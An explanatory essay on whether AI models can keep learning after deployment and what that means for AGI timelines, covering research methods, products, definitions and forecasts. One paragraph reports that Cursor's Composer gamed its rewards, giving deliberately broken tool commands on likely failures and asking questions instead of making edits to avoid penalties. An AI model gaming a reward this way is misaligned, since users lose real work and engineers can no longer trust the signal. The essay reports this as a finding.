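*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) gives some theoretical support for self-distillation. It proves, for a simplified model of reasoning, that the method can preserve earlier routes to a correct answer, while fine-tuning can overwrite those that conflict with the new ones. But *iSDFT* (2026) calls the original version of the method a "maximum-plasticity choice", because it trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities completely. A more cautious version might move the student only part of the way towards them, so that it learns less from each example but risks losing less of what it already knew.

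### Changing fewer weights, or changing them at different speeds

Another approach, sparse memory finetuning, limits which weights can change. Jessy Lin and colleagues described it in 2025. Their model has a large bank of memory slots and uses only a few for each token. To teach the model a new fact, the method updates only the slots that the model uses much more for that fact than for ordinary text. Slots that help with grammar in all kinds of text therefore stay the same.

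Researchers taught models new facts and then tested them on general knowledge questions. Scores fell by 89 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71 per cent after a common method that trains a small add-on. They fell by only 11 per cent after sparse memory finetuning, which updates a small number of memory slots, although the model learned the new facts equally well. The experiment dealt with facts, which may be easier to keep apart than skills, since a skill such as writing clearly probably draws on many slots.

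Nested Learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google presented in 2025, goes further by changing the design of the network. Some parts update their weights very often and others rarely, so the fast parts can take in recent information while the slow parts retain for longer what has proved useful. An experimental model named Hope did better than several other designs of similar size at predicting text and finding details in long documents. The models were small and the tests were far shorter than months of work, so it is not yet known whether the slow parts would retain the right information.

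### Products that learn from their users

At least one company has updated a commercial model's weights in response to daily use. Cursor makes a code editor, and its model Composer writes and edits users' code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions and turns their reactions into rewards. For example, Composer gets a higher reward if its edits stay in the code. The company then uses the rewards to adjust the weights, tests that the new version hasn't got worse, and releases it.

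The gains were modest. In trials with users, Composer's edits survived 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. But the gains came from real work, and the cycle can repeat several times a day. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik's statement that deployed models learn "essentially nothing" is not quite true of every product, if successive versions count as a single learner.

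Composer could not have learned this way alone. Engineers decided which reactions should count as rewards, and they had to correct those choices when Composer exploited them. At one stage they discarded any attempt in which Composer got a tool command wrong, so Composer learned to give broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. Later it learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Without a change to the rewards, it would have edited less and less.

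The updates to Composer's weights also reflect what works for users in general, so a programmer who corrects it one day can't expect it to remember the correction the next. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organisations.

Other companies already sell something similar. Inc. Russia reports on Trajectory, an American start-up whose customers take an openly available model, connect it to their own applications and have it retrained automatically on feedback about its work. The customers include Harvey, whose system analyses contracts. Trajectory's founders say people must stay in control of the training, because unsupervised self-improvement could be dangerous. A ZenML summary for software engineers describes a similar arrangement at the online-shopping company Shopify, where people define measures of quality and the company trains a model on data from daily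 use. Shopify's model reportedly gave better results than leading general models and cut costs by 96 per cent. This is a vendor's account of a success, and the model had a narrow job.

Technical necessity is only one reason people still arrange how these systems learn. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes continual updating as a problem of trust. A company has to make sure that the model won't reveal one customer's data to another, that nobody can corrupt it by deliberately sending bad feedback, and that engineers can find out what changed and restore an earlier version. A lesson in a notes file raises some of the same worries, but an engineer can open the file and delete the line. Gradient Flow expects updates to the weights to appear first in busy, valuable work with clear feedback. Programming fits that description, while Patel's example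 of an election campaign is at the other extreme.

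## Does the limitation make artificial general intelligence distant?

The products that learn from daily use do so in narrow jobs, and engineers still decide what counts as doing well. A critic can therefore maintain that no general system learns lastingly for itself, and that AGI is not near. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. AGI requires a certain ability, such as lasting learning from experience.
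2. Present systems lack it.
3. Nobody will supply it soon.
4. So AGI is not near.

The conclusion about when AGI will arrive depends on line 3, which people often leave unstated. Lines 1 and 2 show only that AGI doesn't exist yet, not how far away it is. In 1902, neither a working aeroplane nor a machine that could translate speech existed. The Wright brothers flew the next year, but speech translation took most of a century.

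*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) lists problems that any plausible AGI would have to solve, including learning a task from about as much experience as a person needs, gaining new knowledge without destroying the old, and adapting when the environment changes. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) names several kinds of learning an AGI should be capable of, from forming concepts to watching others. But these lists can't show how long it will take to meet the requirements.

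Doubts about lines 1 and 3 also add up. Let *r* be the probability that AGI requires the ability, and *q* the probability that, if so, nobody supplies it by a given date. Then

probability of AGI by that date ≤ 1 − *r* × *q*

Someone who is 90 per cent sure that AGI requires overcoming this limitation, and 80 per cent sure that nobody will overcome it by 2032, should put the chance of AGI by then at no more than 28 per cent. Other obstacles may lower the figure further. For this limitation alone to bring the chance below one in a thousand, both probabilities would have to be above 99.9 per cent.

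### The case for a long wait

Some sceptics put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand, mainly because machines learn so slowly. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II by studying human games and then playing against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even a professional player who had practised 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have played for only about 23 years, so AlphaStar needed about 2,600 times as much play. Players also keep inventing new tactics. A person who loses to one can adapt over the next few games, but a program with frozen weights can't learn from its defeats.

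More data could make up for slow learning, but only where the data exist. Most psychotherapy sessions go unrecorded for privacy, and few people record the negotiations behind large business deals. Computing power is also limited. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2025 that repeating the scale-up of reinforcement learning that companies had already done would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. These limits are serious obstacles to reaching AGI just by scaling up today's training, but they are much weaker reasons to doubt that somebody could find a better learning method within six years.

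Part of this case is out of date, though the point about slow learning has held up better. In late 2025 a sceptic could say that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any science, and that the best systems scored under 30 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. By the following summer, a model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, and the top score on the benchmark was above 90 per cent.

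Expert opinion offers some support for the view that AGI is distant. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the question of whether scaling is enough "arguably the central disagreement" in the field. It cites an estimate that developers will run out of good public text between 2026 and 2032. But the survey respondents were judging current approaches, not predicting when AGI will arrive, and someone who answered "very unlikely" might expect a better method soon or only in the distant future.

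LeCun regards language models as a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, yet he has at times put AGI only several years away. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving, estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that it would take about a decade to work through what models lack, including continual learning. He called the problems difficult but solvable, and based the estimate on his general experience of the field. He also warned that self-driving cars were still far from finished, with few on the road and people in remote centres helping them.

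Karpathy's estimate of a decade would put AGI in 2035, about when a child who is eight today will leave school. People who agree with him could reasonably call that near or distant.

The best support for line 3 is historical, but the record is mixed. Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting for 37 years, and after 39 years Cyc was still not learning by reading. But OpenAI published its first GPT paper in 2018, which few people outside the field noticed, and seven years later language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2018, someone could have made a long list of what programs lacked, but would have had little idea how soon it would shrink.

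Predictions of rapid progress have a poor record as well. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that machines would outdo radiologists within about five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. That didn't happen across the industry, but Anthropic later came close, reporting that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026.

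### Doing without the ability

Line 1 may be wrong, or true only on a strict definition of AGI. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes two writers who think the lack of continual learning matters less than critics suppose. One of them, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, says that models stuck near their present level without it would still have "a transformational impact". That could be true even if such models never became AGI, so his point is more about how much AGI matters than about when it will come.

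Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects continued scaling to produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". On this view, continual learning doesn't have to be solved separately, because a strong enough model with a long context and good notes will behave as though it had learned. The Earthborne Rangers results lend this some support, since newer models began to improve with practice even though their weights stayed fixed, but ten playthroughs of a board game are very different from a year of office work.

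Speed and low cost might also compensate for slow learning. A system that works a hundred times faster than a person could reread every published trial of a treatment or try thousands of approaches to a proof, and it wouldn't matter that a good doctor or mathematician needs fewer trials or attempts.

Self-driving taxis carry passengers without a driver, but their software needed far more practice than a teenager needs to learn to drive. To make the service possible, companies restricted the cars to certain areas, employed people to assist them remotely, and spent years on this one job. If every occupation needed similar effort, machines might eventually do most work, but it would take a long time, and each change in the work would require more engineering.

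### When AI does some of the research

Even if AGI needs a new method of learning, models may help researchers find it. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, estimates how quickly AI will take over the work of AI companies. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

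In August 2026 the group published a simple way to estimate when this will happen. It starts from the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, *u*, and assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate. If *d* is the doubling time and *U* the speed-up at which the milestone arrives, then

months to go = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, puts *u* at 2, *d* at 5 months and *U* at 20. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which points to spring 2028.

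The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. A study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks the way it recruited programmers made the figure too low. The wait becomes 33 months if *u* is 1.2, and about 42 months if *u* is 2 and the doubling time is ten months. Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time draws partly on surveys of Anthropic's own staff, who may overrate the help they get.

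The formula also assumes that any ability models lack either won't matter for writing software or will arrive soon enough to keep the trend going. The group's members allow for some problems of this kind in their personal forecasts. Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent, and its nearly 90 per cent chance by January 2035 to 80 per cent. Eli Lifland thinks data shortages could lengthen the wait.

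An Automated Coder also might not know which experiments were worth running. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at this kind of judgement on tasks with checkable answers. But in two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, which used older models, the original researchers rejected the agents' work. Some experiments would also remain slow, however quickly a machine writes the code. Testing whether a system can keep learning a job for six months may take much of that time, unless researchers can simulate the job.

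### Did 2026 solve continual learning?

In August 2025 Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Patel and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, saw continual learning as a major obstacle, and Patel did not expect a solution within the next few years.

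By late November 2026, Douglas's prediction had not come true in its ordinary sense. No leading general model was known to keep what it learned over months of work for one employer. The best system on Continual Learning Bench achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey from August, still ranked continual learning for the leading models as the top priority on the way to AGI, and noted that there was no complete theory yet for systems that combine a model with memory and tools.

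Progress that year included self-distillation, Cursor's frequent updates and models that improved at a board game. Other designs are further from use. According to Transformer, Google's Titans, first published in December 2024, pairs a frozen main network with a small one that updates its weights whenever something surprising happens. This loosely resembles the brain, in which the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex changes slowly.

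Douglas didn't define "satisfying", so his defenders might accept less than a critic would. Amodei's remark set no date, so it can hardly be proved wrong. The progress so far fits his optimism, but it also fits Karpathy's estimate of a decade, because a problem that will take ten years to solve should look partly solved after one year.

If somebody solves continual learning, the effects may come quickly. *Continual Learning in Transition* describes an argument that a model could pool what all its copies learned, so that one system would in effect learn every job. A person who masters accountancy can't pass the skill directly to a million colleagues. The lack of continual learning could therefore hold AGI back for years, but we could infer little from that delay about how fast AI would advance afterwards.

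### Has AGI already arrived?

In early 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AGI already existed. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they looked for real competence in many kinds of mental work. They sorted the evidence into three levels: passing a Turing test, performing like an expert, and making revolutionary discoveries. They think current models meet the first two and that few people meet the third.

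They also argue that general intelligence doesn't need to be perfect or resemble human thought. It doesn't need a body either, they say, because the physicist Stephen Hawking's intelligence did not depend on his ability to move. They reject the demand that it learn instantly, because we don't ask that of people.

This answers only an extreme version of the learning claim. Employers don't expect new employees to learn instantly, but they do expect them to improve over several months. Chen and colleagues could point out that some people with severe amnesia can't do this either, and that we don't call them unintelligent. The comparison is fair, but many such people can't hold a job on their own. A machine with the same limitation might count as generally intelligent and still be unable to replace most workers.

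Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their short reply in *Nature*, that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high test scores can't establish it. They recall a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people and could then do so with new photographs, yet nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason.

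Quattrociocchi and colleagues' more recent evidence comes from comparing how people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The final verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgement and models tended to answer confidently. This is a real weakness that an average score would hide, but reaching an answer differently doesn't by itself show a lack of intelligence. The researchers also cite an economist's forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. Slow adoption could keep the gain that small even if the machines were very able.

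Part of the dispute is philosophical. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces Chen and colleagues' conclusion to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. Searle would have rejected that premise however well the models scored. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes Chen and colleagues for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two meant the same thing.

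How close AGI is depends on how it is defined. R&D World reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said AGI had been achieved, by which he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. By contrast, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that even human intelligence isn't truly general and that no single learning method works best for every problem, which would mean AGI can never arrive if it has to be truly general.

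### Ten abilities and one zero

A more precise definition shows how much depends on memory. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. It tests ten abilities drawn from a leading theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, mathematics, vision and speed, and weights them equally. An AGI would score 100 per cent, while GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent.

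Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, such as the name of someone the user introduced the day before. A system that was perfect at everything else would score 90 per cent and fall short of AGI. Marcus co-wrote the paper, so he and Chen disagree about whether AGI exists partly because they set different requirements for it.

Hendrycks and colleagues call long contexts and searches of stored documents "capability contortions" because they use one strength to hide a weakness elsewhere. They think a long context takes too much computation and fails on work that lasts days or weeks. But several of their example tasks, such as recalling a shopping list, look easy for a product that keeps notes. If the test is what a system can do, the notes should count. Excluding them would make the definition require a particular mechanism as well as a result.

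The way of combining the ten scores matters too. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing new can really be generally intelligent, since an average lets other strengths make up for the zero. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter family of averages:

score = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*)/10)^(1/*p*)

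When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, which was 58 for GPT-5 in the version of the results he used. As *p* falls, low scores reduce the result more. At 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together), and GPT-5 gets 16. Averaging over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 gives 24.

These stricter figures have a weakness, because they depend on how zeros are handled. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with one millionth of full marks. If he had used one hundredth, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been 39 instead of 16, even though its memory would have been no better.

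The formula also affects how far away AGI seems. If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0 to 30 per cent and nothing else changed, the ordinary average would rise from 58 to 61 and the geometric mean from 16 to 55. Someone judging by the geometric mean would think AGI had come much closer, even though the ordinary average had barely changed.

### What the forecasts measure

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must do at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks better than a professional who outperforms 90 per cent of colleagues. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked its panel, which includes superforecasters (people with an unusually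 good record of predicting events), how likely it was that most members would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and in what year they would agree if they did.

Anthony (2020) posted the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions. The question's rules, which Manifold restates for its own betting market of the same name, require a single system to pass several tests. In one, judges question the system for two hours in text, images and sound and try to expose it as a machine. In another, it must assemble a model car. The table compares the latest forecasts available.

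| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Outperforms top professionals in all non-physical occupations | Happens before 2100 (80% likely) | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | The same (80% likely) | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, Halstead | Automated Coder | Progress as fast as technically feasible | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
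| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a fixed set of tests | None | October 2032 |

The experts' median of 2050 leaves out the 20 per cent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. With that chance included, their answers imply roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40 per cent chance by 2050, and they don't reach an even chance until some time between 2050 and 2065. Halstead's dates would also be later if he allowed for governments or companies slowing the work down. An Automated Coder need not be able to do any job other than coding.

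Different definitions may explain much of the gap between Metaculus and the experts. A machine could pass the Metaculus tests without continual learning, because neither a two-hour conversation nor assembling a model car requires it to remember last month. Such a machine would have much more trouble outperforming the best solicitors and managers, who rely on years of experience with particular clients and staff. However, the experts' definition leaves out physical work, which assembling the model car requires.

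These forecasts change over time. The Metaculus date was June 2033 in October 2025, with a range from 2028 to 2045, and Longterm Wiki's copy from March 2026 showed September 2032. The experts' forecast for one benchmark soon looked too cautious. In the spring survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 a model would complete 80 per cent of software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR reported a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

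The panel was too cautious about one benchmark, but that doesn't prove it is too cautious about AGI, because progress on tests may not carry over to whole occupations. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all had shortened their estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable. It concluded that the forecasts neither rule out AGI arriving soon nor establish that it will.

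### Danger without general intelligence

Denning thinks machines may never match human intelligence, but he still considers them dangerous. These views are compatible because a model needs skill and access to do harm, but may not need lasting memory or much common sense. A model that can break into a computer can do so on its first try, and thousands of copies can try at once. The AI Futures Project judged in August 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against current AI agents. Danks, who believes AGI has arrived, worries about systems that can "dramatically impact the world without being mediated through a human", a concern that would remain even if he were wrong about AGI.

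A lack of common sense can itself be a hazard. A model that plans to carry water in a slotted spoon does no damage in a chat window, but the same kind of mistake could cause great damage in a system that controls payments or machinery.

Frozen weights offer some protection against users who send bad feedback on purpose. They also let safety testers examine a model before release and know that users will get the same one. If the model went on learning after release, the test results would gradually cease to apply.
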